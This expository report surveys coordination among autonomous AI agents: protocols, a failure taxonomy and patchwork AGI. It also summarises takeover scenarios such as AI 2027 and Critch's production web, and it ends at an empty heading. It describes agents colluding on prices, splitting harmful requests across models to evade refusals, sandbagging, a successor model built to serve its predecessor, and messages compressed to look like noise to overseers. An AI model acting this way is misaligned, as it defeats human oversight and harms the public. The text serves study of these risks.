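# Coordination among large numbers of autonomous AI agents: scenarios, evidence and governance

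## What coordination among AI agents means, and the three stages of the scenario

An AI agent is a language model equipped to pursue a task over many steps, using tools and acting without a person approving each step. Agents coordinate when they adjust their actions to what other agents do or will probably do. Companies increasingly run agents in groups. Some groups are teams that one developer assembles, and others form when agents with different owners meet in a market, on a website or in a shared codebase. Researchers study these groups because they can do things that a single agent cannot, and because they can fail in ways that no member would alone. Some authors describe a path from separate agents to one connected system that does most of the work in a company or an economy.

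### Agents and instances

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an agent as a model that works in a loop. It plans how to make progress, acts through a tool, observes the outcome and plans again. If a user wants a broken program repaired, a simple chatbot only suggests a fix, while an agent edits the file, runs the tests, reads the error message and edits the file again.

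Software around the model makes this possible. Reid and colleagues call the part that runs the loop the harness. It turns the model's text into actions and the results back into text. The scaffold is the further software that gives the model particular tools, files and memory. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), calls all of this the "harness", and the distinction matters little. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines agents more briefly as "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop", a definition the programmer Simon Willison quotes with approval. Words such as "plan" describe a pattern of output here. Reid and colleagues also use such words, but explicitly caution that they do not imply human-like understanding or intent.

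An instance is one running copy of a model. Since a model is software, its owner can copy it at will. Developers can therefore spread the huge cost of training over millions of instances, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). A team of agents is often many instances of the same model. Early examples in Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) include Grok 4 Heavy, which ran several agents in parallel on one task, and Claude Code, which handed parts of a programming job to subagents.

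According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), only three things separate any agent from any other: the underlying model, the scaffolding and the context. Two instances of one model can therefore differ only in their scaffolding and context. Context is the text that the model has to work with at a given moment, including its instructions, the documents it has opened and the results of its earlier actions. One instance may have a customer's complaint in its context while another has a warehouse inventory, so they work on different tasks. Notes that the scaffold saves for one instance do not reach another unless somebody connects their memory.

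When a thousand instances of the same model are running, none has access to what the others have read. Their judgments are still not independent, because the same training gave them the same tendencies. Anthropic expects them to act much more alike than people would in the same situation, so if one makes a bad decision, many others are likely to make it too.

### How agents affect one another

Agents can coordinate by sending each other direct messages. They can also coordinate through an orchestrator, an agent or program that divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents. If those agents never contact each other, one agent's discovery helps the rest only if the orchestrator passes it on. Agents can also coordinate through shared files, forums or code repositories, without addressing a message to anyone. An agent that rewrites a shared file, for example, changes what every agent that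 opens it later will see.

Agents can affect each other even more indirectly through prices. If one agent buys up the cheap stock, all other buyers face a higher price and may have no way to tell who caused it. Agents can also affect each other by competing for limited capacity. In *Levels of Agentic Coordination*, Chopra (2025) imagines an agent that tries to buy concert tickets the moment they go on sale, at the same time as two million other agents. A minute later, the site has crashed and the price has jumped to $800, although none of the agents have communicated with each other.

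Two open standards now cover much of the explicit traffic. The Model Context Protocol standardises how an application built on a language model connects to outside data and tools. A program that follows it, called a "server", can offer documents, prepared prompts, and functions for the model to run, which any compatible application can use. The protocol's maintainers released the current version on 28 July 2026. Its main software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This figure doesn't measure the number of agents, because automated builds can download the same kit repeatedly.

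Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, lets agents contact each other. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) explains that each agent posts an "agent card" listing its abilities and the address where others can contact it. An agent that needs help looks through these cards, hands a task to a suitable agent and gets the result back, even if a different company built that agent. Version 1.0, released in March 2026, added signed cards, which let an agent verify another's identity. According to the A2A project's documentation, agents need not give each other access to their internal memory or tools.

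The division of labour is less clear in practice than the names suggest. Two agents that use the Model Context Protocol to reach the same database have a communication channel between them, even if nobody intended one.

### Communication is not yet coordination

Both protocols standardise communication, which is the passing of information. Coordination requires at least one agent to change its behaviour as a result. In Chopra's concert example, suppose two friends each send an agent to buy tickets, and one agent tells the other that it has found seats in the upper tier. The agents have only communicated if the second still buys in the lower tier, as it had planned, but they have coordinated if it buys in the upper tier instead so that the friends can sit together.

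Agents can also coordinate without exchanging messages, as drivers do when they all keep to the same side of the road. But agents that do the same thing at the same time aren't necessarily coordinating. The two million ticket buyers act alike because they reason alike, and none of them adjusts to the others. The two cases can look identical from outside, so it is easy to mistake similar behavior among similar agents for coordination.

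Coordination also differs in who arranged it. It is designed when a developer or user set it up. In Anthropic's Research feature, for example, a lead agent receives the user's question and delegates parts of it to subagents, which search in parallel. Coordination is emergent when no designer or user set it up or asked for it. Anthropic's 2026 report gives a small example from a pricing game, in which three to eight agents played rival sellers with identical wholesale costs, each trying to maximise its own profit. Even after the experimenters had removed every direct channel between the sellers, the agents used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion. Equal prices alone do not prove collusion, because fierce competition also pushes sellers towards a single price, but they are good evidence that the agents adjusted to one another without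 being asked to.

There is no sharp line between designed and emergent coordination. A developer who gives agents a forum and tells them to work together has arranged for them to coordinate, but may not have decided anything about how they divide the work.

### The three stages

Scenarios about large numbers of agents differ mainly in how closely the agents hang together, and three stages are enough to sort them.

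- **Single agents.** Each agent works for its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, and makes no noticeable difference to other agents.
- **Interacting populations.** Many agents can affect one another, whoever owns them.
- **A consolidated system.** A connected body of agents does most of the work in some domain and behaves as a unit, under one controller or under none.

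Single agents become a population simply by coming into contact with each other, for example through a website they all use. They don't need a common goal, and nothing inside any agent has to change. Interacting populations already exist, though in February 2025 Hammond and colleagues still described groups of advanced agents as relatively rare. In July 2026 some 1,200 OpenAI agents organised themselves during an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, and by August the Agentic AI Foundation listed A2A as in production use in supply chains, financial services and mobile phones.

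Agents in contact with one another form a consolidated system only if they also come to depend on a common direction or a common infrastructure. The direction might come from an owner, an orchestrator, or a goal on which the group has converged. Infrastructure here means whatever the agents need to keep operating, such as a payment system, a register of identities or a shared store of memory. Shared dependence is not sufficient, however, since many websites depend on the same few hosting companies and people don't regard the web as a single actor.

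Hammond and colleagues ascribe a goal to a group, and so treat it as a unit, only where doing so helps to predict the group's behaviour. It would be odd to say that a single termite aims to build a mound, but ascribing that aim to the colony predicts its behaviour very well. They call their discussion of such emergence among advanced AI agents "necessarily quite speculative", although their report otherwise illustrates every kind of risk with at least one case study. Whether a group acts as a unit is also a separate question from how capable it is. A network might be generally capable even if no single agent in it is, an idea called patchwork AGI (artificial general intelligence), and its agents might still pursue different goals.

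The stages are a way of sorting scenarios, and one doesn't have to lead to the next. Trading agents might go on trading for decades without fusing, as human traders have. A company could build a single orchestrated system for all its accounting without starting from an open population of agents, and a consolidated system could split up again if its owner cut off access to the infrastructure. A scenario that moves through all three stages needs an argument for each of the two transitions, and the first is much easier to argue for. Contact between agents spreads because it is easy and useful, but that is little evidence that they will end up unable to work separately.

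### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Populations of agents can go wrong even when they are far from consolidating. The most commonly used taxonomy of these failures, from Hammond and colleagues, sorts them by whether the agents have the same goal and whether we want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents fail despite having the same goal. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. When the two shared a simulated road, they failed to clear a path for emergency vehicles in 31 of 40 trials, while untrained copies failed in 2 of 40. The researchers deliberately chose conflicting rules, so the high failure rate doesn't estimate how often such conflicts occur. The experiment does show that two agents can block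 an ambulance even when each follows a sensible rule.

In this taxonomy, conflict is any outcome among agents with differing goals that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any. The standard example is an overfished lake. In an experiment described by Hammond and colleagues, Piatti and colleagues had 15 language models manage shared resources, including a lake with a limited stock of fish. Even the most advanced models sustained the resource in only 54% of runs. When one agent took too much, others often responded by taking more.

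In collusion, by contrast, the agents do cooperate, but in a way that harms others. From 2017 many German petrol stations adopted software that sets prices automatically, using past prices, the weather and information about competitors. Profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations, and by 9% across all markets with more than one. Hammond and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the programs had learned to collude. The evidence is indirect, since nobody observed an agreement. The programs were also far simpler than today's agents, which if anything makes the result more worrying, because sellers' software may not need a language model or a conversation to keep prices up.

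The models in the first two examples are long out of date, and more capable ones should do better at some of this. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, which stem from the agents' goals and which greater ability may make worse. The remedies also interfere with each other. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 follow-up from the foundation that published the taxonomy, Anderson worries that training agents to defer to a group makes large-scale collusion more likely, while training them to compete invites conflict.

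### Why checking each agent is not enough

The number of possible contacts grows much faster than the number of agents. Each of *n* agents can meet *n* − 1 others. Multiplying *n* by *n* − 1 counts every pair twice, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. Ten agents can form 45 pairs, and 1,000 agents can form 499,500, which is 11,100 times as many pairs for 100 times as many agents. The same 1,000 agents can form more than 166 million groups of three.

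These figures are upper limits. If 1,000 workers communicate only with an orchestrator, there are 1,000 links to watch. If all the agents are copies of one model, a tester does not face half a million different pairings of character. The copies still differ in the context each brings to an interaction, and no tester can list those contexts in advance.

Some failures appear only when agents interact, which is a bigger difficulty than the number of agents. Each of the two driving models, for example, would have passed a test on its own country's rules. Hammond and colleagues also report an experiment in which Jones and colleagues combined a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that does not. Each model alone succeeded at producing vulnerable code less than 3% of the time. Together they succeeded 43% of the time, because the user could send the difficult but innocent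 parts to the capable model and the harmful parts to the weak one. Having every agent faithfully serve its own principal is not enough to prevent such failures, since faithful agents of rival fishing companies can still empty the lake.

Anderson argues more generally that a group of agents may lack the safety properties of its members and may have dangerous abilities that none of them has. Anderson also reviewed the system cards in which developers publish their test results and found only two examples of multi-agent evaluation: some basic capability tests in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business contest between agents.

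## A network of limited agents that becomes generally capable

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a single AI system that can do any task that people routinely do. Most methods for making AI safe assume that a developer will build such a system and can test it before releasing it. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that general ability may instead first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. If it is right, developers could test every agent individually and still miss the arrival of AGI.

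One agent is often good at what another is bad at. Specialised agents are cheaper for most tasks, so companies will keep using many kinds. Shared protocols let these agents find one another and hand over work. A network can therefore do things that no member can do alone, and with enough variety among its members it might do everything that people can. Tomašev and colleagues call this "highly plausible" but give no probability or date.

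The main example is a financial report that four agents produce together and none could produce alone. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, works out the trends from the figures and the news. Agent A then combines everything into a summary.

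The example doesn't prove much, because the agents differ mainly in their tools, and a developer could give all those tools to one agent. The example is stronger if the agents have different owners. Suppose that only a data company's own agent may query the company's database. Agent A then has to ask that agent for the figures, however good A's own model becomes. Tomašev and colleagues list limited access to tools among the bottlenecks that a network can get around, along with specialised training data and the limited amount of text that a model can work with at once. Limited access is probably the most durable of these bottlenecks, since it depends on property and permission, which a better model does not change.

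### Drexler's services

The idea predates today's agents. Drexler (2019) proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He argued against the common picture of advanced AI as one powerful agent that rewrites itself and pursues goals in the world.

In this model, a service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Translation is a typical example. The system receives text and returns a translation, which completes the task. A superb translation system might need to know a lot of history and chemistry, but its task gives it no reason to make plans about the world. Drexler calls such tasks bounded because they require a limited result with limited resources in a limited time.

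Even a large collection of services would not be general if it were fixed, because somebody would eventually want something it didn't cover. Drexler therefore includes the service of developing new services. The whole arrangement is then generally capable because it can extend itself on request, and no single system needs to be. In a talk published by Effective Altruism as *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler explained that the word "comprehensive" takes the place of "general" in AGI. Such an arrangement can produce agents but does not depend on them.

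Drexler had several reasons for expecting bounded services rather than one general agent. Customers pay for results, such as a proof or a spacecraft design, and no single result requires every skill. Developers can build a broad range of services by automating research and development one step at a time, whereas a general agent that improves itself would need conceptual breakthroughs. Knowledge also comes in loosely connected blocks, so a company gains little by merging its day-to-day work in organic chemistry with its work in customer relations. Drexler saw no reason for AI to be different.

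The report also describes how a request might reach the right service. A program could represent tasks and services as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, with similar things getting similar vectors. To compare a task *t* with a service *s*, it would compute their cosine similarity, (*t* · *s*) / (|*t*| |*s*|), which is higher when the vectors point in more similar directions. Unrelated vectors with many dimensions nearly always score close to 0, so a clearly higher score indicates a close match. Drexler pictures each service as a tile that covers part of the space of tasks. A request that lands in a gap between tiles goes to a service that builds new services. A2A's agent cards serve a similar purpose today, although they don't show how well an agent performs.

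Comprehensive services would make it easier to build a general agent, and Drexler thought it likely that people would do so "unless actively prevented". But he claimed that services would come first and leave little practical reason to take the risk.

Tomašev and colleagues cite Drexler as a precedent but draw a more worrying conclusion. In Drexler's model, developers choose the structure, can test each part and can set some services to check others. Tomašev and colleagues accept that people who build a modular AGI on purpose could include safeguards, but they are more concerned about a network that nobody designed as a whole, where nobody may notice that it has become generally capable.

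### Do better general models remove the need for specialists?

The claim about uneven skills has become outdated the fastest. Tomašev and colleagues observe that models can reason at PhD level about hard problems yet make embarrassing mistakes on easy ones, and that most models cannot complete software tasks of more than about three hours. That figure comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert, and a model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes successfully about half the time.

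In January 2026, the longest measured horizon (the length of task a model can finish, in human working time) was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 soon reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This length was doubling every 3.6 months. A single agent can now do many jobs that would have needed a team a year earlier.

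Drexler's expectations have also held up poorly. In 2019 Drexler wrote of AI systems that "Generality is a challenge, not a default" and pointed out that separate networks recognised faces, played Go and translated French. Large language models have since combined many such skills. An older forum post, *How AGI could end up being many different specialized AIs*, similarly argued that one model trained to make a whole video would produce nonsense, while a chain of ChatGPT for the script, a voice reader and an image generator would work. Single models such as Google's Veo 3 now generate pictures and matching speech together. Drexler has nevertheless kept the framework. The later retrospective *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* still treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services.

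Models' skills remain uneven even as their time horizons lengthen. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress has been quickest where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on real work inside OpenAI and Google to calculate that benchmark-based estimates overstate the length of task that models complete 80% of the time by factors of 33 and 41.

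Models' skills are still patchy, but the hypothesis also requires different models to have different weaknesses, and the evidence for that is much weaker. A network can make up for a weakness only if some member doesn't share it. If every model is poor at judgment, adding more models won't help. Instances of the same model also share their blind spots. Tomašev and colleagues could best reply that agents differ in more than their models. A scaffold for legal work contains legal knowledge and makes the agent reason as the field expects, though it often makes the agent worse at other tasks. Scaffolds, tools and permissions can therefore produce real specialists from one model, but they are unlikely to give the network a kind of judgment that the model lacks.

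### The price of a specialist

Even if one model could do every task, businesses might not use it for all of them. Tomašev and colleagues argue that a frontier model (one of the most capable available) is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. They expect that specialised models might still cost slightly less even if frontier models became much cheaper.

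How much companies rely on specialist agents instead of a general one depends on the cost of mistakes. Suppose a general agent charges $10 for a task and always succeeds, while a specialist charges $1 and checking its work costs another $1. A company that tries the specialist first pays $2, plus $10 whenever the specialist fails. If the specialist succeeds 80% of the time, the average cost is $4. If it succeeds only 10% of the time, the average is $11, which is more than the general agent charges. The specialist is worth trying when its price plus the cost of checking is less than its success rate multiplied by the general agent's price.

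The economic argument is therefore strongest for work that is easy to check. A program can test a piece of code in seconds, but checking a business strategy may take as much skill as writing one. The cheaper, "good enough" option may also be a smaller general model rather than a specialised one. Such a model is weaker than the large one at almost everything and adds no new skill to the network.

The argument from cost explains why people would keep using many agents after someone had built a fully general one, but it cannot show that the network would become general before any single agent did. A network is no longer a patchwork AGI once one of its members is fully general. Better models may therefore make the hypothesis obsolete even if networks remain in use. Tomašev and colleagues think the safe design of agent networks matters whichever kind of AGI comes first, since several general agents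 would also trade and work with one another.

### Finding help and dividing the work

Agents can combine skills scattered across the internet only if they can find them. Tomašev and colleagues therefore emphasize the Model Context Protocol and A2A, and suggest that the spread of such standards may matter as much as progress in the agents themselves. They think a network may not need an orchestrator, because an agent that lacks a skill could ask another agent for help directly or buy the skill in a market.

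Splitting up a task is often harder than finding agents to do the parts. Robin Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* quotes critics of Drexler who object that many complex tasks do not break into separate pieces. They also argue that services needing similar abilities would be more efficient as one system, and that a single general agent would outperform a collection of services at most tasks once someone could build it. The financial report divides easily because each agent needs only a few figures from the others. Working out whether a company is hiding its debts would be harder to divide. A strange phrase in a filing may seem important only to a reader who remembers a particular news story, and the agent that reads the filings may never have seen that story.

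Drexler answers that a single system would have to organise the same subtasks internally, and would merely hide that organisation. He cites a translation system in which a managing component learned to send fragments of sentences to a few small "expert" networks out of thousands. The experts specialised during training without anyone assigning them a subject. This supports the claim that specialisation is useful, but the experts were parts of one network that its developers trained together. Independent agents share only what they write to each other, so a division of labour that works inside a model may fail between agents. Developers have directly compared teams with single agents, and the gains from using a team vary greatly with the task.

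### A gradual or a sudden change

Tomašev and colleagues think a network could become generally capable slowly or very quickly, depending on the cost of connecting agents. A company that wants agents to do its purchasing has to tidy its data, grant permissions and reorganise its staff before it sees any benefit. Economists describe a "productivity J-curve" for technologies such as electricity and computers, in which measured productivity falls while firms reorganise, then rises well above its old level. The network will remain sparse if connecting agents stays expensive, but if standards bring the cost close to zero, adoption could outpace safeguards.

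A better orchestrator could suddenly make the network more capable, because the agents would already have the skills and lack only the ability to combine them. Suppose that a project takes 50 hand-offs between agents, that each goes right 90% of the time, and that nobody corrects the mistakes. The project then has a 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, chance of success. If a new orchestrator raises the reliability of each hand-off to 99%, the chance rises to 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, even though no agent has learned anything. Real agents do catch some errors, which would make the change less abrupt.

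The sudden route depends on the gradual one. An orchestrator can only use agents that it can reach and has permission to use, and connecting them is slow work that must come first. The most plausible sudden transition would therefore come after a long period in which companies connected their agents for ordinary commercial reasons.

### The part that people play

Agents in a network might also pay people for help, such as an expert for a narrow opinion or somebody to visit a building and photograph the boiler. Tomašev and colleagues admit that allowing human help could make the idea trivial, since almost any system looks general if people do the parts it can't. They still count the network as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and coordinate the work while people only carry out narrow assignments.

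By this test, even very heavy use of agents is not enough. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports that the company's research organisation used 3.1 working days of agent effort for every working day of human labour in mid-August 2026. People still set the research priorities and judged the results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's agents took part in more stages of research between January and August but were still rarely used for high-level planning. These findings reflect what people chose to delegate, so they are only indirect evidence of what the agents could have done.

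The line could be hard to draw in practice. A manager who must approve each plan an orchestrator proposes is formally in charge, but if the manager never rejects a plan, or no longer understands the plans, it is difficult to say who sets the objectives.

### How anyone would know

A patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival, unlike a single AGI, which would take a test and pass it. Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for what they call collective capability signatures. The basic criterion is that a network routinely solves tasks that none of its agents can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. To apply it, they would track the hardest tasks that the best groups of agents can complete and how often new combinations of agents produce new kinds of ability.

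Observers would also map which agents deal with which. A stable cluster with heavy traffic among its members might be turning into what the paper calls an "intelligence core". A sudden jump in problem-solving would be especially suspicious if the same agents were accumulating resources and coordinating more closely. If the change is gradual, no single threshold will mark it, so observers would have to follow trends. This monitoring belongs to one of the paper's four layers of safeguards. The other three cover market design, the safety of individual agents and regulation.

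These are reasonable things to watch, but the basic criterion is difficult to apply. The paper does not say how often counts as "routinely" or how many kinds of task are enough. The comparison with a single agent also depends on what that agent may use. If 100 agents solve a problem in an hour, a fair test would give one agent 100 hours and the same tools. If that agent also solves it, the group's only advantage was speed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's account of its November tests, that even single models are becoming harder to measure.

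Somebody would also need to be able to observe the network. A company can record the traffic among its own agents, but in an open population the records belong to many owners, who may not want to share them. Tomašev and colleagues also note that agents do not keep fixed identities, as people in a social network mostly do. An owner can delete an agent and restart it, and an agent can create subagents or act through a proxy. A cluster might therefore persist even as every agent in it is replaced.

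### Whether the network is one intelligence

A network that passed all these tests would be generally capable, but it might not be a single mind or have any aim of its own. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that their agents might form something like a company, which can have goals that differ from those of its members, or something like a financial market, where prices combine the decisions of traders who have no common purpose. In one passage they describe AGI as a "state of affairs" rather than an entity.

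*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) defends calling such a collection intelligent. David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell associate emergent intelligence with compressing knowledge and reasoning by analogy. The paper replies that human intelligence is itself mostly brittle expertise in particular fields, so an "archipelago" of specialised experts should count as general intelligence too. This argument has some merit, because no individual can do every task that people routinely do, and if AGI has to meet that standard, humanity meets it only as a group. But the argument shows at most that a collection can be general, and does little to establish whether it is a single entity.

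Drexler gives a good reason to keep the questions apart. An agent with consistent preferences can rank all the possible outcomes and aim for the best, but a system made of such agents may have no such ranking. For example, three agents might vote on whether a company should expand, sell or wait. The first ranks expanding above selling and selling above waiting. The second ranks selling first, then waiting, then expanding. The third ranks waiting first, then expanding, then selling. Majorities then prefer expanding to selling, selling to waiting, and waiting to expanding, so the group's preferences form a cycle even though each agent's are consistent. Drexler concludes that competing services cannot usefully be treated as one agent that plans ahead.

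This makes some of the feared outcomes of a patchwork AGI less likely, since a network with no consistent aim cannot pursue a plan of its own against anybody. It could still carry out the plans of whoever paid for its services. Drexler also lists agent-like behaviour that arises from interactions among services as a risk, and says that the conditions for avoiding it need further study, so he does not claim that networks will always lack aims.

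## Two ways a population of agents could become one system

A network of agents can be generally capable and still have no direction of its own. Two well-known scenarios describe how agents might come to act as a unit. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), one company runs hundreds of thousands of copies of its own model to do its research, and the copies become an organisation that the company can no longer control. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a "production web" that nobody owns as a whole. Automated firms with different owners trade more and more with one another, until the economy they form has little to do with people. Both scenarios end in human extinction, but only after many steps, any of which might not happen.

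### One company's copies

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. It draws on trends in computing power and test scores, about 25 tabletop exercises, and comments from more than 100 people. In April 2025, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates ranged from 2028 to 2035. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, knowing that any particular detail might be unlikely.

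The story opens in mid-2025 with agents that can order a burrito but often bungle their tasks. OpenBrain concentrates on models that speed up AI research, and the story measures the effect with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier excludes progress from buying more computing power.

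| Date in the story | Model | Copies | Speed compared with a person | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | not given | not given | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | not given | not given | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 200,000 | 30 times | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 250,000 | not given | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 300,000 | 50 times | 50 |

In March 2027, the 200,000 copies of Agent-3 match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, or 1.5 million coders. Yet OpenBrain's algorithms improve only four times as fast as normal, because extra coders don't supply the computing power that experiments need and each additional coder contributes less than the one before. In June, algorithms improve ten times as fast as normal, but overall progress is only about five times as fast, because about half of normal progress comes from growth in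 computing power, which continues at its usual rate.

OpenBrain deliberately trains the copies to work as one organisation. Once Agent-3 can do all the coding, the company gives it exercises in which a thousand copies must make research progress together, and scores the result. Agents also share memory banks. By June the copies form something like a corporation inside the company, with managers and subdivisions, although research would still slow by half if the human researchers left. By September staff have begun to say "Agent-4 did this" to mean the whole collective.

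AI 2027 distinguishes the collective's aims from those of its members. A single copy of Agent-4 doesn't resist being shut down, because copies start and stop all the time in ordinary work. The collective, however, tries to preserve itself and gain resources for the same reasons human organisations do. Doing so helps with almost everything else, and groups that neglect it tend to lose out to groups that don't. This is one of the least supported parts of the scenario, and AI 2027 calls its account of what goes on inside the models "best-guess speculation".

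Agent-4's aims go wrong because its training mostly rewards success at hard tasks, and rewards honesty reliably only where somebody can check the answer. It becomes disposed to keep doing AI research and gain influence, with almost no regard for what people want. OpenBrain gets a warning when Agent-3, which tests Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety research, which suggests that they had been underperforming on purpose. But a Chinese rival is only two months behind, and the oversight committee votes 6–4 to carry on.

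In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests instead of following the rules of OpenBrain, the company that developed it. Some 400,000 copies of Agent-5 share a global memory and work as a "near-perfect hive mind". They advise politicians, manage factories and win the trust of nearly everyone. In 2029 Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart propose a peace deal under which a jointly designed system, Consensus-1, replaces them both. The public believes Consensus-1 will serve both countries, but it serves a compromise between the two AIs' interests. Consensus-1 has no rival, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. *AI 2027* also has an ending in which OpenBrain slows down and people stay in control.

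So even the story about one company's copies depends on a bargain between two systems with different goals. The story assumes that machines able to design a successor with chosen goals could also design one that keeps a treaty, though it says each side would still have to check that the other was really replacing its old system.

### How a group of copies differs from one mind

Ngo considered groups of this kind five years earlier, in *AGIs as collectives* (2020). Ngo argues that anyone who trains an AGI will have good reason to copy it, and that the copies will do better work if they share what they learn. Each copy is generally capable by itself and can take on any role, unlike the limited members of a patchwork AGI. Ngo compares such a group with a single AGI that could do the same amount of intellectual work.

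The group may be easier to understand from outside because its members have to communicate in some standard language, which people might be able to read. Developers could make the group easier to understand by limiting how much its members can send. But one commenter pointed out that agents with little room for messages have a reason to compress them, and a well-compressed message looks like noise to anyone who doesn't know the method.

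*AI 2027* assumes that developers give up this advantage. From Agent-3 onwards, the models reason and store memories as long lists of numbers instead of text. When the authors wrote the scenario, they knew of no leading company that had done this with its main models, but they guessed it would become worthwhile by April 2027. They say that if the agents kept reasoning in mostly honest English, people would notice misaligned goals much more easily and the story would be more hopeful.

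A group can also reorganise itself, as a firm can, whereas training fits the parts of a single network tightly together, which makes the network more efficient. Ngo argues by analogy that a person with a brain twice the normal size would be much cleverer than two ordinary people working together.

A group of agents is harder to retrain on a new objective than a single AGI, because when the whole group receives one score, it's difficult to tell which agent deserves the credit. For example, one agent might start to learn a useful skill but get in the others' way while it is still clumsy. The group's score would fall, and the agent would learn to stop practicing the skill.

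Ngo tentatively expects a group to pursue goals less single-mindedly than one AGI, because its members may want different things. But competition within the group could also push the whole group towards dangerous behaviour, which would be hard to correct because retraining is difficult. Ngo does not conclude whether a group or a single AGI is safer, and thinks this depends mainly on how developers train the members.

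The agents in Ngo's group each learn from their own rewards and cooperate when it suits them, whereas OpenBrain trains its copies together and scores their joint result. OpenBrain's copies are therefore between Ngo's group and a single mind, and they have less reason to develop conflicting goals. If Ngo is right about the importance of training, whether a company rewards its agents individually or as a team could matter more than how many it runs.

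### The production web

In Critch's scenario, a large system forms without anyone setting out to build it and without the need for a dominant company. Several firms sell software that recommends profitable business decisions, and managers find that it can do most of their jobs. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms negotiate faster and start to trade mostly with each other, in materials, construction, utilities and robot manufacturing. Together they eventually make everything they need.

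People benefit greatly from this at first because goods become extremely cheap. The low prices also make the firms hard to restrain, since regulators who judge companies by their benefit to consumers can't show any harm. The firms switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and auditors lose the records they relied on. Board members no longer know whether their companies are serving people or merely keeping them quiet. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the firms too much to stop them, and the firms gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

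Critch retells the story with different details. Engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate instead of being bypassed. Some countries try strict rules, then drop them as business moves to countries with looser ones. In the fastest version, automated organisations that trade in a new digital currency transform the economy within about a year. Every version ends the same way, because the pressure to produce more cheaply has the same effect no matter who gives in to it first.

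Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. A group of friends walking to a restaurant is an example. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it matters little who leads. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one person to leave it. Similarly, Critch argues, correcting or shutting down one AI system may achieve little if competition soon leads to a replacement. Developers should still make each system safe, but somebody also has to reduce the competitive pressure.

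The production web is a consolidated system only in a loose sense. It has no orchestrator or shared plan, and Critch deliberately avoids calling it an agent. Its firms might even be fierce rivals. They behave as a unit because they depend on one another's products and all face the same pressure.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the argument from firms to the other large systems that people live under. A government that relies on its citizens for taxes, labour and soldiers has practical reasons to look after them. Those reasons weaken if AI can provide the revenue and do the work, even if no official wishes anybody harm. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose their influence in this way, without a sudden leap in AI's abilities or openly hostile AI.

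*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and a similar scenario, points out that such accounts assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people steadily lose influence. This assumption is a strong one, because AI progress relies on chip factories, power grids and financial markets, and a society that was losing control of its institutions might not keep all of these running smoothly. A serious breakdown would be bad, but it would also give people a chance to notice the problem and change course.

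### Would loyal agents prevent it?

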